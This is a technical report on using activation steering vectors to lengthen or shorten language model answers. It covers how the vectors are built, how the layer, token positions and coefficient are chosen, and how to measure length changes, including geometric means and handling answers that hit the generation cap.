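# Activation steering for verbosity: how added vectors change the length and detail of a language model's answers, and how to measure the effect

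## What does it mean to steer the length of an answer?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. As the model processes text, a program adds a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally, called activations. This changes the output. Researchers have used steering vectors to make models more or less sycophantic, to switch the format or language of an answer, and to make answers longer or shorter. This report covers the last use.

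The technique requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Many of the models tested have fewer than 10 billion weights, and results from them may not hold for the largest language models, which have hundreds of billions or even trillions.

### How a model writes, and how it stops

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Other languages use more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

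A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin give a small example with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 per cent. The program then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation.

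A model ends its answer with a special end-of-text token. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these systems, assigns a symbol to the position of this token. The length of the answer is that position minus the length of the prompt. Experiments also set a generation cap, the maximum number of tokens the model may write. If an answer reaches the cap before the end-of-text token appears, its full length is unknown.

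The length of an answer depends on chance and on how probable the end-of-text token is at each step, not on a separate length setting. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, answer each of a set of grade-school maths problems ten times without steering. The answers averaged a little over 220 tokens, and each was typically about 35 tokens longer or shorter than the median length of the other nine.

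### What the added vector does

A language model passes each incoming token through a stack of layers to compute the scores. The stack has from 12 to 96 or more layers, according to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. The activations that matter most for steering are in the residual stream, a vector for each token that is updated at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream before adding its own output. Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and components called attention heads can copy it from one token's stream to another's.

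This additive design makes steering simple to carry out. At a chosen layer, the program replaces the residual-stream vector h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient, the number that scales it. A coefficient of zero gives back the original model, and a negative one pushes the opposite way. Many experiments repeat the addition at every token the model writes.

This example uses two dimensions to show the arithmetic, though a real residual stream has hundreds to tens of thousands. Suppose that h = (2, 1) at the end of a sentence and v = (0.6, 0.8). The model can either end the text or start another sentence. The score for the end-of-text token is −0.5 times the first number plus −0.25 times the second, and the score for starting another sentence is fixed at 0. The table shows the results for three coefficients. Its last column assumes that the chance of stopping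 is the same after every sentence, so the average number of sentences is one divided by that chance.

| Coefficient | h' | End-of-text score | Chance of stopping | Average sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.25 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 0 | (2, 1) | −1.25 | 22% | 4.5 |
| +2 | (3.2, 2.6) | −2.25 | 10% | 10.5 |

The toy example leaves out the later layers of a real model, which process the residual stream after the vector is added. These layers are nonlinear, so doubling the coefficient may not double the effect and can even reverse it.

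Within limits, though, the length of a real model's answers does change gradually with the steering coefficient. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) built a vector for conciseness and added it to Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. When asked for a film plot, the unsteered model wrote 324 words. With coefficients of 5, 10, 20 and 40, it wrote 228, 203, 81 and 23 words. A graph of length against coefficient is called a dose-response curve. Dividing the steered length by the unsteered length for the same prompt gives the length ratio, which here is 0.07 at the strongest setting. These figures come from one illustrative prompt, but answers to a set of 50 prompts also got shorter as the coefficient rose.

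### Length, verbosity and detail

The 324-word plot opens in a city called New Haven with a shy artist named Alex, whose art comes to life. The 23-word plot is a single sentence about a nameless girl who saves her village. Steering clearly made the answer shorter, but it may not have made it less verbose, because most of what disappeared was story rather than padding.

Take the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" A short answer is:

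> At 100 °C.

A padded answer is:

> Great question! You want to know the temperature at which water boils at sea level. The temperature at which water boils at sea level is 100 °C. So the answer is 100 °C.

And a detailed one:

> Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. The boiling point falls with air pressure, so at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C and pasta takes longer to cook.

Length is the number of tokens or words in an answer. Both of the longer answers have 33 words, so they can't be distinguished by length. Verbosity means using more words than the content needs. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) defines a response as verbose if and only if the same meaning could be expressed in fewer tokens. The padded answer is verbose because it could be cut to "At 100 °C" without losing any meaning. Detail is additional content, and the same cut would remove it from the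 detailed answer, which also covers the effect of pressure, the figure for 3,000 metres and the pasta.

Evaluations often don't distinguish length from detail. *SAGE* (2025), a user simulator for testing AI agents, rates verbosity from 0 to 4 and gives a very long response a 4 whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), Borisov, Gröger and colleagues wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each of 304 prompts, the shortest one that is still correct and clear, and they count only the characters a model writes beyond it. They argue that without such a baseline, a length measure mixes necessary content with surplus.

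Even that method would give the padded and the detailed answer about the same score. Borisov and colleagues chose prompts for which brevity is ideal, so any extra fact counts as surplus. Zhang and colleagues similarly told models to use a single phrase if possible, kept only questions whose reference answers have at most three words, and flagged every response of more than three tokens as verbose. They list five kinds of padding: repeating the question, vagueness, strings of alternative answers, needless formatting and "verbose details". Whether a detail is padding therefore depends on what the person asking needs, so the detail about pasta in the mountains is padding in a quiz answer but useful to a cook in the Andes.

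Steering with a "verbosity vector" may add padding, content or both, and you can't tell which from a token count. You need a separate check of content fidelity, which is how much of the unsteered answer's correct and relevant content the steered answer keeps.

### Where the method came from

The idea that directions in a model's internal space carry meaning is older than today's chatbots. In 2013, researchers could solve some analogies with arithmetic on word vectors, and image-generation researchers found directions that added a smile to a face. The term "steering vector" originally had a much narrower meaning. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) gives the original definition, under which a vector is a steering vector for a particular sentence only if adding it makes the model write exactly that sentence when it chooses the most probable token at every step. The experiments used a version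 of GPT-2 with 117 million weights and 256 text sequences, and an optimisation procedure had to search for each vector.

*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to compute a steering vector without the search. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt. With a vector made from "Love" minus "Hate", GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without it.

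A single pair of prompts differs in more than the intended property, and incidental differences in wording end up in the vector too. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore used hundreds of contrast pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The two inputs in a contrast pair ideally differ only in the property to be steered. Averaging the activations on each side and subtracting one average from the other gives a difference in means, in which much of the noise cancels. Their pairs were multiple-choice questions with opposite answers filled in, and their seven target behaviours included sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, but not length. Stolfo and colleagues later applied the same approach to length by comparing requests with and without an instruction such as "The answer should be brief".

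### Why length is a useful test case, and a treacherous one

A steering vector's effect on length can be measured by counting, without a judge to score each answer. Testing a sycophancy vector on free-form answers does require a judge. Panickssery and colleagues used GPT-4, which scored answers from 1 to 10, so any quirk in its scoring affects the result. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), a study of steering in models whose weights are stored in fewer bits, pairs two targets for this reason. They are sentiment, which a trained classifier scores, and the length of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, which the study calls "judge-free". Counting is especially useful for length because language-model judges tend to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality, as Borisov and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

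But many things change the count. In the toy example, the steering vector lengthened answers because it lowered the score of one token. Any other vector that lowered that score by the same amount would have lengthened them just as much, even if it had nothing to do with length inside the model.

Damaged output can also be mistaken for successful steering. Panickssery and colleagues found that large coefficients degraded the quality of free-form text, and in a few of the format-steering runs by Stolfo and colleagues the model produced nonsense or repeated itself. A model that keeps repeating itself may never produce the end-of-text token, and simply counting the length of its output would make steering towards verbosity look effective. Outputs that hit the length cap, fall into repetition or end immediately without any text are termination failures. *Steering Under Compression* excludes failed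 outputs from its length measurement but reports their rate alongside it as a main result, because steering towards verbosity can cause more failures and the failed outputs can be unusually long.

Steering might also affect length indirectly, by changing how uncertain the model is. Across five datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that verbose responses came with higher uncertainty in the model's predictions. This correlation doesn't show which causes the other, but if uncertainty does produce padding, a vector that only makes a model less sure of its next token could lengthen answers while the text still reads normally.

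Merzouk and colleagues found that the effect of steering on answer length varied by layer. They trained a linear probe, a linear function of the model's activations, to estimate how many tokens remained in an answer. Then they steered Llama-3.1-8B along the probe's direction at three layers. A coefficient of +4, which should lengthen answers, made them longer at layer 24 and shorter at layer 8, while at layer 16 most answers reached the length cap. The result at layer 24 is orderly over a range of coefficients, but the researchers chose both the layer and the range after looking at the sweep. They also didn't test a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector, so adding an arbitrary vector at layer 24 might also have changed the length.

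## How is a verbosity vector built and applied?

Stolfo and colleagues derived their conciseness vector by comparing prompts, while Merzouk and colleagues derived theirs from a probe. Other researchers compare finished answers, or use an optimiser to search for a vector that makes certain answers more likely. A vector built by any of these methods can also capture features that tend to accompany long answers, such as hard questions, late token positions or a particular layout, and adding the vector may change those too.

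### Comparing instructions

Stolfo and colleagues started from ordinary requests, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi". The model read each request twice, once alone and once with the instruction to be brief. For a separate verbosity vector, the instruction asked for a long answer instead. Both times the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the input, when the model has read the whole request and is about to write. At a given layer, the vector is

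v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

where N is the number of requests, xᵢ is the recording for request i alone and xᵢ⁺ is the recording with the instruction. They then divided v by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

u = v / ‖v‖

The result has a norm of 1, so the coefficient alone determines how far the activations move.

Suppose the instruction shifts a two-dimensional residual stream by (3, 1) for a request about football and by (3, −1) for one about cooking. Averaging the two shifts cancels the part that depends on the topic and leaves (3, 0), the part common to both requests.

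*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that, of all the single vectors you could add to every x, this average minimizes the mean squared distance to the matching x⁺. But the proof concerns activations, not answers, and it applies to any difference between the two sides. Any feature that differs in the same way across all the pairs remains in the average, just as brevity does.

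An instruction pair compares a plain request with one that includes a length instruction, so part of the vector may reflect constraints in general. Comparing "Give a short answer" with "Give a long answer" would remove that part, because both prompts contain an instruction.

A vector can also encode the words of the instruction it was built from. Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from instructions to avoid a certain word, but adding them made the model more likely to use that word, so they had to build a vector for including the word and subtract it. They also multiplied their format vectors by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores, to see which tokens each vector made more likely. The vector for answering in Urdu gave high scores to "Islam" and "Pakistan", so it carried a topic along with the language. The same check takes seconds for a conciseness vector. If the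 top tokens are words like "brief" and "short", the vector may push the model to write about brevity.

### Comparing answers

The alternative is to let the model read long and short answers and compare its activations on those. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, give a clear recipe, though they wanted to change a model's style so that competitors couldn't easily train on its output. They collected a plain answer to each question, then a second answer from a prompt that asked for the target style. They threw that prompt away and ran the model on the original question followed by each answer. For verbosity, the formula becomes

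v = (1/N) Σ (āᵢ(verbose) − āᵢ(terse))

where āᵢ is the average of the residual stream over all the tokens of one answer to question i. *Steering Under Compression*, by Bhandari and Wade, also uses verbose and terse texts matched by prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, had a stronger model rewrite each response in two opposite directions, with 200 pairs for each of four behaviours, one of which was verbosity.

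Matching answers by question matters because harder questions get longer answers. If you sorted unmatched answers by length and compared the longer half with the shorter half, the vector would contain difficulty and topic as well as verbosity. Having one writer produce both versions also matters, because the writer's habits (in *VSPO*, those of the rewriting model) then appear in both and largely cancel.

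*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) pairs the model's own verbose chains of thought with concise ones from GPT-4o, which was told to reason in mathematical notation with as little English as possible. In the sample pair, about adding three polynomials, the verbose version has 603 tokens of conversational prose and checks every sum twice. The concise one has 251 tokens, mostly equations under numbered headings. The two sides differ in length, but also in authorship, notation, layout and re-checking, and these other differences don't cancel out across the pairs. That may not matter if the goal is only to use fewer tokens, since re-checking adds tokens too, but it matters a great deal if the vector is supposed to isolate verbosity.

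Azizi and colleagues recorded only the final token of each text:

v = (1/N) Σ (h(question + concise) − h(question + verbose))

The vector is calculated as concise minus verbose, so adding it shortens the output. In the sample, the verbose text's final token comes about 350 positions later than the concise text's, so the vector also includes anything in the residual stream that changes with position.

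Averaging over the whole answer doesn't solve this, because the average token position is about 300 in a 600-token answer and about 50 in a 100-token answer. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the first 50 tokens of each text when building vectors for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. That works for stories, but many terse answers are shorter than 50 tokens. For a verbosity vector, a simple remedy would be to average both answers over the same number of opening tokens, though this would ignore the later parts of the long answer.

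Scherbakov and colleagues also measured how many examples it takes to build a stable vector. They built pairs of vectors for the same concept from separate sets of stories and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With eight stories on each side, the similarity was only 0.39 to 0.47 for the median concept. With 128 it was 0.91 to 0.93, and with 500 it was above 0.99. Even the eight-story vectors classified new stories by side fairly well, so accurate classification is weak evidence that the direction is stable. Azizi and colleagues used 50 pairs, so if verbosity behaves like the story concepts, a second set of 50 would have given a noticeably different vector.

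### Using a probe's weights

A linear probe needs no pairs. Merzouk and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream at every token of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to grade-school maths problems. The probe computes

predicted remaining tokens = w · h + b

where h contains the activations of all the layers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The part of w that belongs to one layer, divided by its norm, serves as the steering vector at that layer.

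The probe predicts remaining length with an average error of about 37 tokens, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. But remaining length falls by one with each token, so activations associated with many remaining tokens are also associated with being near the start of the answer. As a control, Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the remaining counts within each answer, so that a probe could learn whether an answer was long but not how far along it was. This control probe's error was 67.6 tokens, barely better than guessing the median. Nearly all of the original probe's accuracy therefore comes from tracking progress through the answer. Steering along its weights may work by making the model's activations resemble those from earlier in an answer, which isn't the same as making the model more verbose.

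Difficulty and topic are a problem here too, because some questions in the training data have long answers and others have short ones. A separate probe that predicted total length from only the end of the prompt had an error of 42 tokens. A simple model given only the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5, and guessing the median gave 58.7. Superficial features of the question accounted for about half of that probe's advantage over guessing the median. The remaining-length probe also transferred poorly. After training on grade-school maths, it beat the median guess on only one of four other datasets, a set of multiple-choice questions with written reasoning.

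Probes have another problem, unrelated to the data. The weights that best predict a quantity may not point in the direction activations move when that quantity changes. Suppose the first of two activations equals remaining length plus some disturbance, and the second equals the disturbance alone. The best prediction is the first minus the second, so the weights are (1, −1). But when remaining length rises, only the first activation changes, so the direction of change is (1, 0). Steering with the probe's weights would also push down the second activation, which is unrelated to length. Comparing the average activations of long and short answers would give (1, 0), provided the disturbance has the same average in both. The problem is worse if the probe reads all layers but only one layer's weights are used for steering, because those weights may correct for something at another layer.

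### Searching for a vector

An optimiser can also adjust a vector until adding it has the desired effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses bidirectional preference optimisation to make a model more or less inclined to seek a relationship with its user. Each question in the training data has a target answer and an opposite one. For verbosity, these would be a long answer and a short one.

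Let Δ(r) be the change in the log-probability of answer r when the program adds d·v to the activations, where d is +1 or −1 at random. The optimiser changes v to reduce

loss = −log σ(dβ [Δ(target) − Δ(opposite)])

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1 in that study, governs how far the steered model departs from the original. When d is +1, the loss falls if adding the vector favours the target answer. When d is −1, it falls if subtracting the vector favours the opposite answer. The same vector therefore has to work in both directions.

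The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so training a vector to raise it unintentionally favours long answers. If a vector raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 400-token answer gains 4 and a 40-token answer gains 0.4. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) reports this side effect in a related method. The researchers wanted a vector for the style of different tutors, but at a coefficient of 1 the model also wrote longer replies, which they attribute to the unnormalised sums. A verbosity vector trained this way would look successful partly because the loss function favours length.

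Dividing each sum by the number of tokens removes this advantage. In a later version of their work, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) replaced the difference formula with a search for a vector, using a length-normalised objective of this kind and 100 verbose–concise pairs. They also limited how far the vector could shift the model's output probabilities during the search. Normalising doesn't remove the differences within the pairs, so if the concise texts contain more equations, a vector that makes equations more likely will still lower the loss.

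### Does the source text matter?

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether the activations come from instruction pairs or answer pairs. They tried to make three models with 7 to 9 billion weights mention a given thing, adopt a style, refuse requests or write nonsense. A run counted as a success only if a judge model found the target behaviour and the text was still readable. For each source of activations, they tried many layers and coefficients and kept the best result. The table gives the average success rates.

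| Text the model reads | Activations at last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

Activations from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour worked best, although the prompt doesn't display the behaviour. Using only answers that displayed it worked worst. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends on activations from just before the model produces the behaviour, when it is preparing to do so.

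They tested this with tasks such as giving the antonym of a word. Activations recorded after "big", when the model is about to write "small", steered it far better than activations from text that already contained "small". When they took vectors from prompts with answers and removed the component along a direction recorded just before the behaviour, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

The most successful vectors came from taking the activations for a question with an instruction and three worked examples, then subtracting those for the same question alone. When averaged, these vectors raised success to between 55 and 86 per cent, depending on the model. Subtracting activations for examples of the opposite behaviour instead gave 35 to 60 per cent. Stolfo and colleagues build their brevity vectors in much the same way as the most successful ones, subtracting activations for the plain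 request from those for the request with an instruction. This is a reason to use the plain request as the baseline, even though it leaves a general "instruction" component in the vector.

None of the targets was verbosity, and there are reasons to doubt that the ranking applies to it. A verbose answer stays verbose throughout, so each token in it also comes just before more verbose text. Ye and colleagues use this to explain why averaging over answers works fairly well for styles. Azizi and colleagues' 2025 vector also substantially shortened chains of thought, even though it was recorded at the last token of a finished answer, a position that did poorly in the table. It may have worked because their concise and verbose texts differed in so many ways.

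### Choosing the layer

Most studies steer at a layer near the middle of the model. Bhandari and Wade chose the halfway layer of each of their four models in advance: layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Scherbakov and colleagues tried every layer in the middle third of three models and found a broad range that worked. Choosing the layer before seeing the results is easy to defend, but the chosen layer may not be the best one.

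The other approach is to search. Stolfo and colleagues tried a subset of layers on held-out requests and checked the output's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and tends to be high for garbled text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a two-stage search. The researchers first tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers on five questions, and kept the combination with the strongest effect among those with an average coherence score of at least 75. They then tried steps of 0.1 around the chosen coefficient, with the same minimum coherence score.

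Without such a condition, a search for the longest answers in the sweep by Merzouk and colleagues would have picked a setting that stopped the model from finishing most of its answers. At that layer-16 setting, most answers hit the cap and the average length was 798 tokens, far more than at any coefficient up to +8 at layer 24. The condition should therefore include a limit on termination failures, and the search should use different prompts from the final test.

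### Choosing the tokens

Stolfo and colleagues add the vector at every token, including those in the prompt, because models tend to drift away from instructions as they write. Ye and colleagues add it only during generation, not to the prompt. *Steering Under Compression* adds it at the last position at each step, so the final prompt token and every token the model writes receive it once, and the rest of the prompt stays unchanged.

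Because of this difference, a one-step test can miss damage that last-position steering does to a 300-token answer. Bhandari and Wade first used a multiple-choice test to measure the harm from steering. The program compares the scores of the possible answers after the model reads the question, which takes a single step. The vector therefore entered only once, and accuracy stayed flat at every coefficient. When they added the vector at all positions, accuracy fell from 80 to 36 per cent. They switched to maths problems with written reasoning, where the vector enters at every token.

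In a chain of thought, a program could also add the vector only at paragraph breaks, where the model either begins another step or moves on to its answer. This would influence the number of steps while disturbing the wording inside each step less, though attention can still carry the change into later tokens. The program would add the vector far less often, so a coefficient tuned for adding it at every token would probably be too small.

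### Setting the coefficient

The meaning of a coefficient depends on whether the vector has been normalised. The 2025 version of *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* keeps the raw difference, so a coefficient of 1 moves the activations by the average gap between verbose and concise texts. Stolfo and colleagues, Merzouk and colleagues, and Bhandari and Wade scale the vector to a norm of 1, so their coefficients give the distance moved, in the units of the model's activations.

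For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues compute a new coefficient at every token. They measure how far the activations already point along the unit vector u, a quantity called the projection, and add exactly enough to reach a target:

c = z̄ − x · u

where z̄ is the average projection on prompts that contain the instruction. In the first section's toy example, the residual stream was (2, 1) and the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has a norm of 1. The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If the target is 3.5, the coefficient is 1.5. A token whose projection is already 3.4 gets a coefficient of only 0.1.

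For length, they set the coefficient by hand because they wanted a range of lengths, not a single target. There may be another reason to avoid a fixed target. If the direction tracks how much of the answer remains, the activations' projection onto it should change as the model writes. Holding the projection at one value would erase that change and could leave the model without a signal that it is nearly done.

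Azizi and colleagues instead chose the largest coefficient that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original ones. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and set a limit ε of 0.001. Their formula includes a correction for how sharply the model's response to the vector curves. Without curvature it reduces to

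largest coefficient = 2√ε / a

where a is the size of the change in the token scores per unit of coefficient. If one unit changes the scores by 0.1 in total, the limit is about 0.63.

Even a limit of 0.001 on the divergence at each token can't guarantee that the answer as a whole stays close to the original, because the effects on length add up. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step, so that it writes 100 tokens on average. Raising that chance to 1.5 per cent, with the other tokens keeping their relative probabilities, gives a divergence just under 0.001 but shortens the average answer by a third, to 67 tokens.

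### Comparing coefficients across models

The same coefficient can steer one model weakly and another strongly, because their residual streams differ in size. Bhandari and Wade measured the average norm of the residual stream at the layer they steered. The table lists this norm beside the largest coefficient at which lengthening answers still caused few termination failures.

| Model | Largest coefficient with few failures | Residual norm | Coefficient ÷ norm |
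|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 10.4 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 9.4 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 267.1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 200 | 403.3 | 0.50 |

The raw coefficients span a 50-fold range, but dividing them by the residual stream norm reduces this to less than sixfold, so most of the apparent difference between the models is a difference in units. Dividing by the norm also changes the models' order. Relative to its residual stream, Qwen tolerates less than a fifth as much steering as Llama, even though its raw coefficient is five times as large.

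Some researchers build this division into the method. Ngo and Chattopadhyay multiply the coefficient by the norm of the residual stream at each token:

x' = x + α‖x‖u

Scherbakov and colleagues multiply it by the layer's average norm instead, and use coefficients of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. The choice between the two should matter little in Llama and Qwen, where the norms at intermediate layers typically vary by 10 to 15 per cent around their average, according to *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Gemma's norms vary much more because it has extra normalisation steps after its attention and feed-forward components, so a per-token coefficient could behave quite differently there.

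Norms also differ between layers of the same model. Ngo and Chattopadhyay cite earlier work that found roughly exponential growth from the first layer to the last. This may explain part of the result from Merzouk and colleagues, who used the same coefficients at layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that length changed in an orderly way only at layer 24. By Bhandari and Wade's figure for layer 16, a coefficient of 4 is about 43 per cent of the norm there. It is probably a larger share at layer 8 and a smaller one at layer 24. Comparing the layers at equal shares of the norm would show whether layer 24 responds differently or was only steered less strongly relative to its norm.

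A relative coefficient is only a starting point. Llama's limit of 0.85 would translate to a coefficient of 227 in Qwen, where failures begin at 60, while Mistral's limit of 0.38 would translate to 155 in Gemma, which is safely within Gemma's range. The limits are approximate because Bhandari and Wade tested only certain coefficients, with about ten prompts for each in a run. The norm can also be misleading because, as they note, a few activations in a language model can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Those few can dominate the norm while the vector acts mainly on the others. Anyone who moves a verbosity vector to a new model or layer therefore has to measure the dose-response curve again, including the failures.

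## How should a change in length be measured?

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16 with a coefficient of −12, which should shorten answers. The mean length rose from 230 tokens to 318, but the geometric mean of the per-prompt length ratios (explained below) was 0.41, so by that measure the answers became 59 per cent shorter. A quarter of the answers reached the 1,024-token generation cap, and the rest averaged about 80 tokens. A measured change in length therefore depends on the unit, the kind of average and the treatment of answers that never finish.

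### Tokens, words and sentences

Tokens are a good unit for measuring length within one model, because the model can stop at any token, and generation limits and computing bills are based on token counts. Words are better for comparing models, at least in languages that put spaces between them, because model families split text into tokens differently. 200 tokens from Llama and 200 from Qwen may hold different amounts of text. Sentence counts are a poor substitute for either, since sentence length can change too. In the film-plot example from Stolfo and colleagues, raising the coefficient from 5 to 10 reduced the number of words but increased the number of sentences from 9 to 10, because the average sentence fell from about 25 words to 20.

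Layout also changes the counts. "You need flour, sugar and eggs." is one sentence of six words. As a bulleted list, the ingredients alone are three words. A program that splits text at spaces still counts six, because it counts each bullet marker as a word, and a program that looks for full stops finds no sentences. The problem is worse for code, where splitting at spaces makes `total=sum(prices)` one word and `total = sum(prices)` three, though the two lines do the same thing. If a verbosity vector also makes lists or code more common, part of the measured change in length is a change in layout. It helps to strip list markers before counting words, count code separately from prose, and report how many answers contain lists or code, with and without steering.

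Repetition inflates every unit. A model that writes the same 20-token sentence 50 times has produced 1,000 tokens and 20 tokens' worth of content.

If a model reasons before it answers, the tokens in its reasoning and its answer should be counted separately. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with a cap of 256 tokens. The reasoning used all 256 and the average answer length was zero, which a single total would not have shown.

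### From lengths to an effect

The simplest summary is the difference between the mean steered length and the mean unsteered length. Multiplying it by the number of requests gives the extra tokens to pay for. But prompts with long answers dominate it. Suppose steering doubles one answer from 50 tokens to 100 and leaves another at 1,000. The mean goes from 525 to 550, a difference of 25 tokens and a ratio of 1.05, which describes neither answer.

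Per-prompt length ratios, here 2 and 1, give each prompt equal weight. An ordinary average of ratios is lopsided, though: a doubling and a halving average to 1.25, when they ought to cancel. The geometric mean avoids this by averaging logarithms:

geometric mean ratio = exp[(1/N) Σ ln(sᵢ / uᵢ)]

where sᵢ and uᵢ are the steered and unsteered lengths for prompt i, and N is the number of prompts. A doubling and a halving now give exactly 1, and the two answers above give 1.41. The formula fails if any answer is empty, because zero has no logarithm.

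Logarithms also suit the way answer lengths vary. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, had two models of 7 and 8 billion weights answer each prompt 16 times. Lengths typically differed from the prompt's median by 11 to 18 per cent, but occasional answers were very long. In six prompts shown in detail, the longest answer was two to four times the median. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports a larger sample of 100 answers to each of 1,000 chat prompts. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of length follows a bell curve, scored 60 per cent on goodness of fit, while a log-t distribution, which allows more extreme values, scored 93 per cent. Rare long answers therefore still raise the geometric mean, though much less than the ordinary mean.

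The median per-prompt ratio barely changes when one answer is extremely long, but it can miss a real effect. If steering triples the length of 40 per cent of the answers and leaves the others unchanged, the median ratio is 1.

A summary's length can be measured relative to its source. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) divide the number of tokens in the summary by the number in the source to get a compression ratio, then subtract the same ratio for a reference summary. If a 100-token source has a 45-token reference and the model writes 60 tokens, the difference is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. A difference near zero means the summary is about as long as the reference, but an average near zero over many summaries can also mean that half are far too long and half far too short. For measuring the effect of steering alone, the compression ratio adds nothing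 to the length ratio, because the source length cancels when you divide the steered compression ratio by the unsteered one.

Users often want answers within a limit, such as "at most three sentences", and the most relevant measure is then the share of answers that meet it. Stolfo and colleagues measured this share for limits of one to five sentences on 200 prompts. The share doesn't reflect the size of the change. Under a five-sentence limit, cutting an answer from six sentences to five counts as a success, but cutting one from twenty to six does not. Answers that are shortened too much also count as successes, since a one-sentence or even an empty reply is within a five-sentence limit. To guard against this, Stolfo and colleagues also plot the whole distribution of lengths.

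### Answers that hit the cap

Statisticians call an answer that hits the cap a right-censored observation. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) defines such data as containing either the time of the event or the time observation stopped, whichever came first. Here the event is the end-of-text token, and observation stops at the cap.

This invented example has five prompts and a cap of 2,048 tokens:

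| Prompt | Unsteered tokens | Steered tokens | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 200 | 240 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 150 | 180 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 250 | 2,048 (cap) | at least 8.2 |

Steering lengthened four answers by 20% and made the fifth run until it reached the length cap. The next table summarises these data in four ways. It also gives the results for a lower and a higher cap, assuming that the fifth answer is stuck in a loop and would reach any cap.

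| Measure | Cap 1,024 | Cap 2,048 | Cap 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 1.92 | 2.95 | 5.00 |
| Geometric mean ratio | 1.53 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Median per-prompt ratio | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Median of survivors ÷ median of all unsteered answers | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Raising the cap raises both the ratio of means and the geometric mean, even though the vector is unchanged. The median per-prompt ratio stays at 1.2 because the fifth ratio is above the median no matter where that answer would have ended.

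The figure of 1.05 comes from dropping the capped answer and dividing the median of the four remaining steered answers (210 tokens) by the median of all five unsteered answers (200 tokens). These medians cover different prompts. Prompt 5 had the second-longest unsteered answer, so removing only its steered answer makes steering look weaker than it was for any prompt. The unsteered answers to the same four prompts have a median of 175 tokens, which gives a ratio of 210 ÷ 175 = 1.2.

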